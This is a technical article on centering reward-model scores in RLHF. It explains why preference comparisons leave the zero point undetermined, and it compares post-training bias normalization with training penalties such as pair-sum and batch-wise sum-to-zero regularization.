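# Centering reward model scores at zero: training penalties and after-training shifts

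## Why do reward model scores have no natural zero?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Engineers train it on human choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick among the language model's responses. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

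The training data record which of two responses a person preferred, but not how good either one was. A reward model therefore learns differences between scores, and the data don't determine where zero falls. Engineers who want a meaningful zero have to set it themselves by centering the scores. Some subtract a constant from the scores after training, and others add a penalty during training that pulls scores toward zero.

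### What the comparisons record

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then sample responses from that model, ask people which ones they prefer, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. People compare responses because, as Wu and colleagues note, labelers often find it hard to give a single response a numerical score.

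For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The data set covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and their disagreement affects the scale of the scores.

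Preference data don't set a zero point for reward model scores. A contractor who finds both responses excellent but slightly prefers the first leaves the same record as one who finds both dreadful but slightly prefers the first. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so contractors never judge whether a decent limerick is better than a decent explanation of compound interest.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

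To get from choices to scores, engineers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its original form. Each item i has a strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

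P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. In a reward model the items are responses, and the network computes the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin.

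Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, a margin of 1.5. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been about 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5, or of −7.0 and −8.5, would still give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20.

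### Two offsets and a scale

The general statement takes two lines. Let C(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)]
= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

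When the Bradley-Terry model is used to rate chess players or football teams, and chains of games link all the players, the results determine the gap between any two ratings. Only a constant added to every rating remains free. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits the identifiability theory for this classic setting to a 1957 paper by Ford. Human comparisons of responses amount to thousands of separate small tournaments, one per prompt, because responses to different prompts are not compared with each other. Each prompt therefore has its own free constant.

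A *global offset* is one constant added to every score the model gives, so it cancels when someone compares any two scores from the same model, even for responses to different prompts. A *prompt offset* is the C(x) above, which may differ from prompt to prompt and so cancels only between responses to the same prompt. If C(x) adds 3 to every answer about cooking and nothing to answers about law, the model still ranks the cooking answers correctly among themselves, but an engineer who keeps the top-scoring tenth of a mixed pool will keep too many cooking answers.

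The Bradley-Terry loss does constrain the scale of the scores, though not their zero point. Ouyang and colleagues read the difference of two scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first response, which gives one unit of score a definite meaning. Suppose that 82 percent of people prefer the first response in the earlier pair. A margin of 1.5 then gives an average loss of 0.475 over many labelers. Doubling both scores raises the margin to 3, which corresponds to a prediction of 95 percent, and the average loss rises to 0.596.

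| Change to the scores | Bradley-Terry loss | Ranking within a prompt | Ranking across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one constant to all of them | same | same | same |
| Add C(x), different for each prompt | same | same | can change |
| Multiply all by a positive number other than 1 | generally changes | same | same |

The constraint on scale depends on disagreement in the data. If every pair had a unanimous winner and the network could fit them all, larger margins would always lower the loss and the scores would grow without limit. In practice people disagree, and engineers usually stop training after one pass through the data. Researchers can also check the scale against people's choices. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, plotted how often their reward models picked the response people preferred at different margins, and compared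 the result with the logistic curve. Accuracy rose with the margin, though it did not match the curve closely. The zero point cannot be checked this way because no observed choice depends on it.

### Where the offset comes from in a real network

Algebraically, the loss permits any offset in the scores, but a trained network still ends up with a particular one, mostly because of its architecture.

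Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and put a small linear layer, the head, in its place. The network reads prompt and response as one continuous text and summarizes it in a vector h, commonly taken at the last token, and the head computes

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a single learned number, the bias. The obvious guess is that the global offset lives in b. But the margin is w · h(x, y⁺) − w · h(x, y⁻), and b has dropped out of it. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and for b this rate is zero. In the worked example the gradient of the loss is −0.18 with respect to the preferred score and +0.18 with respect to the other. The bias enters both scores equally, so it receives the sum.

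The bias therefore keeps its starting value, although weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters a little at every step, would move it nearer to zero. The starting value is small. *Hugging Face's The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's original 2019 code, reports that OpenAI set the reward head's bias to 0. The standard linear layer in PyTorch, the programming library that much of this work uses, draws the bias at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the length of h. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is at most 0.016 in either direction. Some common heads have no bias.

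So a large offset has to come from w · h. Let s(x) be the average of h over the responses to prompt x, and write h(x, y) = s(x) + d(x, y), where d is what distinguishes one response from the others. The score becomes

r(x, y) = [b + w · s(x)] + w · d(x, y).

The bracket is the same for every response to x, so it cancels in the margin along with b. It contains whatever the network has encoded about the prompt, such as its topic, language or length. Its average over prompts acts as the global offset, and its variation from prompt to prompt is the prompt offset. (Even this split depends on which responses one averages over, and the comparisons do not settle that either.)

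Unlike b, the bracket changes during training. A plain gradient step on one pair changes w by an amount proportional to h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). For another prompt x₂, this shifts the level w · s(x₂) in proportion to the dot product of that difference and s(x₂), which is rarely exactly zero. The same step also alters the layers that produce h. The level of the scores drifts as a side effect of learning the margins, and nothing in the loss corrects this drift.

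Huang and colleagues trained each reward model four times with different random seeds, on summaries of Reddit posts. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly identical across the four runs, averaging 0.669 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The mean score varied much more, averaging 0.925 with a standard deviation of 2.386. Scores within a single run had a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the mean score varied more between runs than individual scores typically did within one. The team also shifted each finished model so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but they do not say whether they measured the reported means before or after that step. If they measured them afterward, the four models still placed the other summaries at quite different distances from the human-written ones, but the spread would not measure only the offset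 that training leaves free.

Prompt offsets are large too. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored a set of rated responses with six public reward models. They estimated that 34 to 64 percent of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same responses. However, not all of this variation is noise. On an older data set whose ratings do differ between prompts, the average score for a prompt correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Three of the six models had also learned from ratings instead of comparisons. The comparison loss does not constrain the prompt offset, but the offset a network learns could still be informative.

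### Labels that do fix a zero

Reward model scores have no natural zero when the model is trained only on comparisons between responses. People can also label each response on its own. Such a *pointwise* label might say that a summary is factually consistent with its source, that an answer is correct, or that a reply deserves 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Lambert describes reward models that learn from correct and incorrect solutions to a problem. In the simplest version, the network again produces a score, but applies σ to the score itself to predict the probability that the solution is correct. A score of zero means a predicted probability of 50 percent. Adding 2 to that score raises the prediction to 88 percent, which increases the loss if only half of such solutions are correct. The bias b no longer cancels, so training adjusts it like any other parameter.

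Numerical ratings also fix the zero of a reward model's scores. With a squared-error loss, a score of 3.1 for a response that a person rated 3 gives a loss of 0.01, and adding 1 to that score raises the loss to 1.21. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that such a loss pulls the average score for each prompt toward that prompt's average rating, so it fixes both the prompt offset and the global offset. Eisenstein and colleagues could combine several factuality models without adjusting their scores, because pointwise labels had already given the models a common zero. Their models of summary quality and helpfulness, which learned from comparisons, needed an extra term in the loss.

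### How the scores are used

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n*. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. All n responses answer the same prompt, so C(x) shifts their scores equally and the choice doesn't depend on the zero point.

The alternative is to train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name *policy*. Training starts from a *reference policy*, usually the model that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses, and it has to keep the new policy π close to that starting point, since a policy that wanders far enough tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. In the notation of Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the *KL-regularized objective* is

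J(r, π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the log of the ratio of their probability under π to their probability under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Best-of-n also moves away from its starting policy, but not far. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper bound on its KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples.

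Most of the work discussed here maximizes the objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and compares each score with a forecast from a second network, the value function. It makes responses more likely if they score above the forecast and less likely if they score below it. It also limits how much the policy gains from moving far in one update. To make good forecasts, the value function has to learn the typical level of the scores for each prompt, which the preference comparisons do not determine. Adding C(x) to the reward does not change the optimal policy, but Wu and colleagues point out that PPO can still produce different policies from two reward models that encode identical preferences.

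## How is a trained reward model shifted to zero?

The most direct way to remove a global offset is to finish training the reward model, measure how high its scores run on average, and subtract that number from every score it gives afterward. This procedure, *bias normalization*, takes one pass over some example responses and no further training:

1. Choose a reference set of N prompts with one response each. The average score of these responses will count as zero.
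2. Run the finished reward model on all of them.
3. Average the scores: m = (1/N) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).
4. Subtract m from every later score, so that the new score is r₀(x, y) = r(x, y) − m.
5. Freeze m for as long as the reward model stays in use.

Suppose the reference set has three responses, which score 2.1, 3.4 and 0.5. Subtracting their mean of 2.0 shifts the scores to 0.1, 1.4 and −1.5. A new response that would have scored 3.5 now scores 1.5. The reference responses now average zero, though none of them has to score zero.

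### Setting the head bias by hand

The head of a reward model computes w · h + b, so subtracting m gives w · h + (b − m). Engineers can therefore make the shift by replacing the bias b with b − m. The comparison loss never adjusts b, so it is free for this use. If the head has no bias, engineers can store m separately and subtract it from the output.

The shift changes only the global offset, so every margin and ranking stays the same. A reward model that picks the preferred response in 67 percent of held-out comparisons before the shift will pick it in exactly 67 percent afterward, and it will make the same mistakes about people's preferences.

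For their summarization models, Huang and colleagues scored the human-written summaries in their fine-tuning data, whose training portion holds 116,722 of them, and stored the mean score, m, as a bias in the reward head. If the head adds its bias, the number to store is −m, because storing +m would double the offset instead of removing it.

The engineers also need to average only the scores at the markers that end the responses. The network can compute an output at every token, but training adjusts only the one at the end marker. In a sample response that Huang and colleagues print, the outputs at earlier tokens fall as low as −7.04, while the score at the end marker is 0.65. They found that the earlier outputs were almost always negative, so a mean over all tokens would be far too low.

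A smaller discrepancy comes from padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long. The team padded texts on the right when training the reward model but had to pad prompts on the left during PPO. For their 6.9-billion-parameter model, this changed the average score on the fine-tuning data by a negligible amount, about 0.0005.

Sampling error is also negligible with a reference set this large. Scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on validation data. If the reference scores vary about as much, the standard error of their mean is 1.9/√116,722, or roughly 0.006. With 100 reference responses it would be 0.19, which is still small compared with the offsets the team found.

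Those offsets were large, with a mean score of 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The second figure suggests that the team measured the means before the shift, though they don't say so. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 4.8 over human-written summaries would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring summary about 99 percent of the time. But GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the team's best fully trained policy to human-written ones only about 80 percent of the time.

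### Games and simulated robots

The practice is older than language-model RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The reward model scored each time step, and the sum over a clip corresponded to a response's score in language-model RLHF. An Atari clip lasted 25 time steps, so adding a constant c to every step adds 25c to both sums and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

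In 2017, Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They averaged over rewards for single time steps but do not specify which steps. They call this normalization a typical preprocessing step and add that their learning problem does not determine the position of the rewards, which is the same argument that follows from the Bradley-Terry loss.

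They also rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They note that they could have adjusted the learning rate and the bonus for varied behavior instead, but rescaling let them keep the settings they used with the games' real scores. When they trained an ensemble of reward models, they normalized each one separately before averaging.

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) specified their reference set as the annotation buffer, the store of clips that annotators had already compared. Every 100,000 steps of play, or 500 times in a run of 50 million steps, they reset the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over this buffer. New clips entered the buffer as the agent learned, so the zero point moved. The same frame could earn a positive reward early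 in training and a negative one later, even if the reward model's raw output for it had not changed.

Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by trial because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. They justify rescaling by saying that a reward model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary scale. Changing the scale doesn't affect rankings, but it does affect the Bradley-Terry loss, which constrains the scale. So rescaling, unlike shifting, discards something the model learned from the data unless engineers record the scaling factor.

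### From model samples to human demonstrations

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Labelers chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two. The reward model's predicted probability that they would choose a given response was e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Adding the same C(x) to all four scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so this loss doesn't determine the offsets either.

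Their reference set consisted of samples from the reference policy on prompts from the task, and they set both the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. In their earlier reconstruction of the code, Huang and colleagues show how this worked. The program stores a gain g and a bias b and computes each reward as g · r + b. To find them, it first resets g to 1 and b to 0, then scores a batch of sampled responses and takes their mean μ and standard deviation s. It then sets

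g = 1/s and b = −gμ.

If the samples average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then g = 0.5 and b = −1.5. A response with a raw score of 5 gets 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1, which is one standard deviation above the samples' average. The program set g and b this way twice, once before training the reward model and once after.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the scale of the reward model consistent across training. In one version of the experiment, labelers kept sending new comparisons while the policy was learning, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting again from the pretrained language model with a new random head. Without normalization, the level and spread of the policy's rewards could have jumped at each replacement. The reference policy, unlike Ibarz and colleagues' buffer, stayed fixed throughout, so all 20 reward models averaged zero on the same distribution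 of text.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then simplified the step and changed the reference set. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using posts whose writers had added a short summary. After training the reward model, they shifted its scores so that the average score of these human-written summaries was zero. The paper describes the step in one sentence, which doesn't mention rescaling or explain the shift.

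A likely reason Stiennon and colleagues dropped the unit variance is that they collected comparisons in large batches and trained each policy against a finished reward model, so the reward model didn't change during a run. Keeping the original scale also preserved the meaning of the scores. They describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one, which would no longer be true if the scores were divided by their standard deviation.

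For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues followed the same pattern, with labeler demonstrations as the reference set. These were answers that contractors had written to show the model how to respond. They covered about 13,000 training prompts and were separate from the rankings used to train the reward model. The team set a bias so that the demonstrations had a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began, and they mention no change of scale.

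The stated reason for the shift is that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss. This shows that the shift is harmless to the reward model, but not that it is useful, since a mean of 7 or no shift at all would give the same loss. Any benefit has to come from how engineers use the scores later, whether in PPO or when someone reads a score and wants zero to mean "about as good as a demonstration."

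### Why prompt offsets survive

Bias normalization subtracts the same constant from every score, so it removes a global offset but not offsets that differ between prompts. Suppose a reference set has two prompts, A and B, and the reference response scores 5 on A and −3 on B. The mean is 1, and subtracting it leaves 4 and −4, which average zero. The two scores are still 8 points apart, so if that gap came from the prompts and not from the quality of the responses, bias normalization has not removed it.

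Adding a model's own response to each prompt shows how this affects comparisons across prompts. The last column subtracts each prompt's reference score instead of the overall mean.

| Response | Raw score | Minus the overall mean | Minus the same prompt's reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, reference | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt A, model | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Prompt B, reference | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Prompt B, model | −1 | −2 | 2 |

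The model improves on the reference by 1 point on prompt A and by 2 points on prompt B. After the ordinary shift, however, it scores 5 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B. Someone who treated zero as "as good as the reference" would wrongly conclude that the model did worse than the reference on prompt B.

The constant also depends on the mix of prompts in the reference set. With three prompts like A for every one like B, the mean would be 3 instead of 1, and the two reference scores would become 2 and −6. The mix matters little if all the prompts ask for the same thing, as with Reddit summaries, but it matters more for a general assistant. In the ranking data for InstructGPT, about 46 percent of customer prompts asked the model to generate text, 12 percent were open questions and 4 percent asked for a summary. If the reward model scores some of these types higher than others, changing their proportions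 in the reference set would change the constant.

The method in the table's last column has a precedent. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a write-up of an attempt to reproduce the Reddit results with the open-source library trlX, repeats Stiennon and colleagues' sentence about a mean score of zero but gives a different formula. It subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post:

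f(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

Any C(x) appears in both terms and cancels, so this formula removes prompt offsets as well as the global one. Every reference summary scores exactly zero, so their average is also zero. However, the formula requires a reference response for every prompt the policy trains on, whereas bias normalization needs its reference set only once. It also makes each prompt's zero point depend on one person's writing.

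In an example from Huang and colleagues, their reward model scored three summaries of a post about a troubled relationship: −1.66 for the human-written summary, −3.42 for one from the fine-tuned model and 2.87 for one from the PPO-trained model. Subtracting the human-written summary's score would add 1.66 to all three. This would correct the scores if the reward model scores every summary of this post too low, but it would make the other two summaries look better than they are if the person wrote a weak one. We cannot tell which is the case by comparing responses to this post.

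### Does the shift lower variance?

Some later papers explain the normalization as a way to reduce variance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, says that earlier work normalized rewards to an average of zero "for all x" to lower the reward function's variance. The phrase "for all x" describes a separate mean for each prompt, but the formula beside it averages over prompts and responses together, as Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues did.

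The distinction affects the claim about variance. In the two-prompt example, the reference scores 5 and −3 have a variance of 16, and so do the shifted scores 4 and −4. Subtracting one constant never changes the variance of the rewards. More generally, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(r) = E[ Var(r | x) ] + Var( E[r | x] ).

The variance of the scores is the sum of the variation among responses to the same prompt and the variation of the average score from prompt to prompt. Centering each prompt separately removes the second part, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found to be a large share of the total in public reward models. Shifting all scores by the same constant removes neither part. Ziegler and colleagues changed the variance by dividing by the standard deviation.

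*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) makes a more careful version of the argument, based on the variance of the gradients, which are noisy estimates of how to improve the policy. Adding a constant to the reward keeps the responses in the same order but can make these estimates noisier. A simple policy-gradient method weights each sampled response by its reward. If two responses have rewards of 101 and 99, the method pushes hard toward both and must average over many samples to recover the small difference between them. Subtracting 100 changes the rewards to 1 and −1, so the method immediately pushes toward the first response and away from the second. PPO already subtracts a forecast from the reward, so this example doesn't show how much PPO would gain from an additional shift.

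The remedy in that paper is to standardize the scores of each batch of responses during policy training. The program subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, recalculating both for every batch. If the policy's average raw score rises from 1 to 3 during training, a response with a raw score of 2 gets a positive standardized score at first and a negative one later. The average standardized score is zero at both times, so engineers have to track progress with the raw scores.

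### What current training libraries do

Open-source reward-model recipes now differ on whether to shift scores to zero after training. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to the reward-model trainer in the company's TRL library, recommends mean-zero scores "in many scenarios" and notes that people often get them by subtracting the average score. The trainer's listed settings don't include this subtraction, so users have to do it themselves.

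Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its training methods in full, omits this step from *Reward Modeling (RM)*, its instructions for reproducing the reward model for its Tülu 3 family of language models. The page bases its method largely on Stiennon and colleagues' work and takes the head's starting weights from their paper. It follows Ziegler and colleagues in switching off the random deactivation of parts of the network. Its list of implementation details does not include either team's normalization.

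In contrast, OpenRLHF, another widely used library, turns on reward normalization in its example command for PPO. Reward models in its format can store a mean and standard deviation for this purpose. This approach is closer to what Ziegler and colleagues did than to the pure shift used for InstructGPT.

Developers can skip the shift partly because many newer training algorithms already subtract an average from the scores. OpenRLHF lists several, including one it added in September 2026 that uses the batch mean. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* includes another, RLOO, in its basic training code. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. All of these scores contain the same C(x), so the global and prompt offsets cancel before they reach the policy.

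Other developers prefer to center the scores during training. TRL offers a penalty for this but leaves it off by default. *Reward Model Training*, the guide for a smaller library called EasyDeL, describes a similar setting that is on by default.

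## How do training penalties pull scores toward zero?

Engineers can also center a reward model while it trains, by adding a term to the loss that grows as the scores move away from zero. Eisenstein and colleagues add up the two scores in each preference pair and penalize the square of the sum:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)².

Here r⁺ is the score of the response people preferred, r⁻ is the score of the rejected response, and η is a small positive number that sets the penalty's strength. The team wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which makes little sense if each model has its own zero. They used η = 0.01 for both summaries of Reddit posts and a chat assistant's replies.

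The pair from earlier has scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. The penalty is therefore 0.01 × 6.25, or about 0.06, added to a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.20. Lowering both scores by 1.25, to 0.75 and −0.75, removes the penalty without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. For scores of 102.0 and 100.5, the penalty would be about 410.

At this strength, the penalty is small for small offsets and large for large ones. If the midpoint of a pair's scores is c, their sum is 2c and the penalty is 4ηc², or 0.04c². An offset of 1 adds only 0.04 to the loss. An offset of 4.8, the average score that Huang and colleagues found for human-written summaries with their largest model, adds 0.92, which is more than the 0.69 loss from guessing every comparison at random.

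### Sum and margin

The penalty is easiest to understand after a change of variables. Write s for the sum of the two scores and d for their margin. (Both are single numbers here, unlike the vectors s(x) and d(x, y) in the earlier formula for the reward head.) Then

r⁺ = (s + d)/2, r⁻ = (s − d)/2,
loss = −log σ(d) + ηs².

The Bradley-Terry term depends only on the difference d between a pair's two scores, and the penalty depends only on their sum s. If training could set the two scores of every pair freely, the loss would be lowest when d fits people's preferences and s is zero. This holds for any positive penalty weight η, so for isolated pairs, centering doesn't worsen the fit to preferences. A larger η only brings the sum to zero sooner.

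The gradients show the same separation between the margin and the sum. The gradient is −σ(−d) + 2ηs for the preferred score and σ(−d) + 2ηs for the other. In the example, these are −0.13 and 0.23. A step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would change them from 2.0 and 0.5 to 2.13 and 0.27. The margin grows from 1.5 to 1.86, the same increase as without the penalty, while the sum falls from 2.5 to 2.4. Each step removes 4 percent of the sum, so 17 steps would halve it.

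The two gradients now add up to 0.10 instead of zero. The comparison loss alone never adjusts the reward head's bias b, but b now receives this total as its gradient, so training can adjust b to remove a global offset.

Unlike bias normalization, the penalty also acts on prompt offsets, because each pair has its own sum. In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A scored 5 and 6 and those to prompt B scored −3 and −1. If the two responses to each prompt form a preference pair, the sums are 11 and −4. The penalty falls to zero when A's scores become −0.5 and 0.5 and B's become −1 and 1. This preserves the margins of 1 and 2, but the scores no longer reflect any real difference in quality between the two pairs, since both midpoints are now zero.

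### A sign error in the published formula

The formula in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper has a plus sign where it needs a minus. It adds ηs² to the comparison part, a log-likelihood, log σ(d), that training should maximize. Maximizing the total would push the sums away from zero. For the pair at 2.0 and 0.5, the total is −0.20 + 0.06, or −0.14. Raising both scores by 10 increases the total to about 4.9, and raising them further increases it without limit.

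The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula. The text beside it describes the term as regularizing the sums toward zero, and the trained models behaved normally, with average scores between 0.59 and 0.79 for single responses from the fine-tuned policies and ordinary accuracy for their size. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches published methods to settings in the TRL library, prints the formula with the penalty subtracted from the log-likelihood. Negating that whole expression gives the loss above.

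### When comparisons share a response

The argument that centering doesn't worsen the fit depends on no response appearing in more than one pair. Suppose people compare response A with B and B with C, all for the same prompt, and the scores that best fit their choices are 1, 0 and −1. The sum is 1 for the pair AB and −1 for BC. Lowering every score by 0.5 makes the AB sum zero but takes the BC sum to −2, and raising every score by 0.5 makes the BC sum zero but takes the AB sum to 2. The total penalty is smallest, at 2η, when the scores aren't shifted at all.

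No shift can do better because the two sums differ by

(A + B) − (B + C) = A − C.

Both sums can be zero only if A and C have the same score, but people's choices put A two points above C. Only smaller margins can reduce the penalty further. With η = 0.01, the scores that minimize the combined loss are about 0.91, 0 and −0.91. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B drops from 73 percent to 71 percent.

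Rankings produce many such overlaps. If people rank K responses to a prompt and the engineers train on every pair, each response appears in K − 1 pairs. Expanding the squares gives

Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² = (K − 1) Σ rᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ rᵢrⱼ,

where the sums marked i < j run over all pairs. Since the square of the total score is (Σ rᵢ)² = Σ rᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ rᵢrⱼ, this simplifies to

total penalty = η[ (K − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)² ].

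With two responses, the (K − 2) Σ rᵢ² term is zero, leaving only the squared sum of the scores. With three or more, adding the same constant to every score can make the sum zero, but the (K − 2) Σ rᵢ² term stays positive unless every score is zero. For the scores 1, 0 and −1, with all three pairs included, that term equals 2.

The leftover term is really a penalty on margins. Once the scores average zero, K Σ rᵢ² equals the sum of the squared margins over all pairs. The average penalty per pair is therefore

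η × (K − 2)/K × (average squared margin).

For rankings of four to nine responses, like those for InstructGPT, the factor (K − 2)/K would range from 0.50 to 0.78.

### One network for all the pairs

Even a data set with only one pair per prompt doesn't fully isolate the pairs, because the same network scores all of them. It also scores each response separately, without the other response in the pair as input.

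Two nearly identical prompts might ask for a limerick, one about a cat and the other about a kitten. The labeler happened to compare two good limericks for the cat prompt and two bad ones for the kitten prompt. To make each pair's scores sum to zero, the network has to give the weaker good limerick a negative score and the stronger bad one a positive score. It can do that by learning a different offset for each prompt, but this amounts to memorizing which pairs it saw. A network that has learned a general notion of a good limerick will instead give the good pair a positive sum and the bad pair a negative one, and the penalty then pulls all four scores toward zero.

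The cost of generalizing is easy to work out if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same source. Let m be the average score for a prompt and V the variance of the scores around it. Then

E[s²] = 4m² + 2V, E[d²] = 2V,

and so E[s²] = E[d²] + 4m². The penalty still pulls the prompt's average toward zero, but it now includes the full average squared margin. This is also what the formula for rankings gives as K grows, since (K − 2)/K approaches 1.

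Suppose that half of all responses are good and half are bad, and that 82 percent of people prefer a good response to a bad one. Without a penalty, the best margin between the two kinds is 1.5. If the scores are centered, a good and a bad response sum to zero, but two good or two bad responses do not, so the penalty still pulls their scores toward zero. With η = 0.01, the best margin across all pairs is 1.33, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 79 percent for the good response. A real network probably falls between this case and the case of isolated pairs, because it can learn something about each prompt but has little room to memorize individual pairs in a single pass through the data.

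The penalty can also change margins through the individual gradient steps. For a reward head with weights w, its gradient with respect to w is 2ηs(h⁺ + h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors that summarize the two responses. A plain gradient step of size α on the penalty therefore changes the margin on that pair by

−2αηs(‖h⁺‖² − ‖h⁻‖²).

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The step leaves the margin unchanged only if the two vectors are equally long or the sum of the scores is already zero. If the sum is positive, the step reduces the margin when the preferred response has the longer vector and increases it when the other response does. Changing b does not affect the margin, because it moves both scores equally. But b usually contributes little of the correction in a plain gradient step. The contributions of w and b are in the ratio ‖h⁺ + h⁻‖² to 4, and vectors with thousands of entries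 are typically much longer than 2.

### Squaring each score separately

A simpler penalty would square each score on its own. In terms of the sum and margin,

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = (s² + d²)/2.

This penalty pulls the sum toward zero, as the pair-sum penalty does, but it also shrinks the margin directly, even for an isolated pair. For the scores 2.0 and 0.5, it equals 4.25. Shifting them to 0.75 and −0.75 lowers it only to 1.125, because the margin is still 1.5.

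Penalizing squared scores also limits the margin between two responses. This could be useful when everyone agrees on a comparison, since neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the pair-sum penalty then limits the margin of an isolated pair. With a coefficient of 0.01 on the squared scores, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 97 percent for the preferred response.

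The two penalties become much more alike when engineers train on every pair from a full ranking of K responses. Squaring each score separately gives a total penalty of (K − 1) Σ rᵢ². If the scores average zero, the pair-sum penalty gives (K − 2) Σ rᵢ², which is seven-eighths as much for nine responses. An engineer who chose the pair-sum penalty because it doesn't penalize the margins between scores would lose most of that advantage.

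### Centering a whole batch

Instead of requiring every pair to balance, engineers can require only that each training batch balance as a whole. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, call this *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization* (BSR). For a batch of |B| pairs, the average of all 2|B| scores is

m = (1 / 2|B|) Σ (rᵢ⁺ + rᵢ⁻),

and the penalty is λm², where λ sets its strength. They used λ = 0.001 in their main comparisons, with batches of 128.

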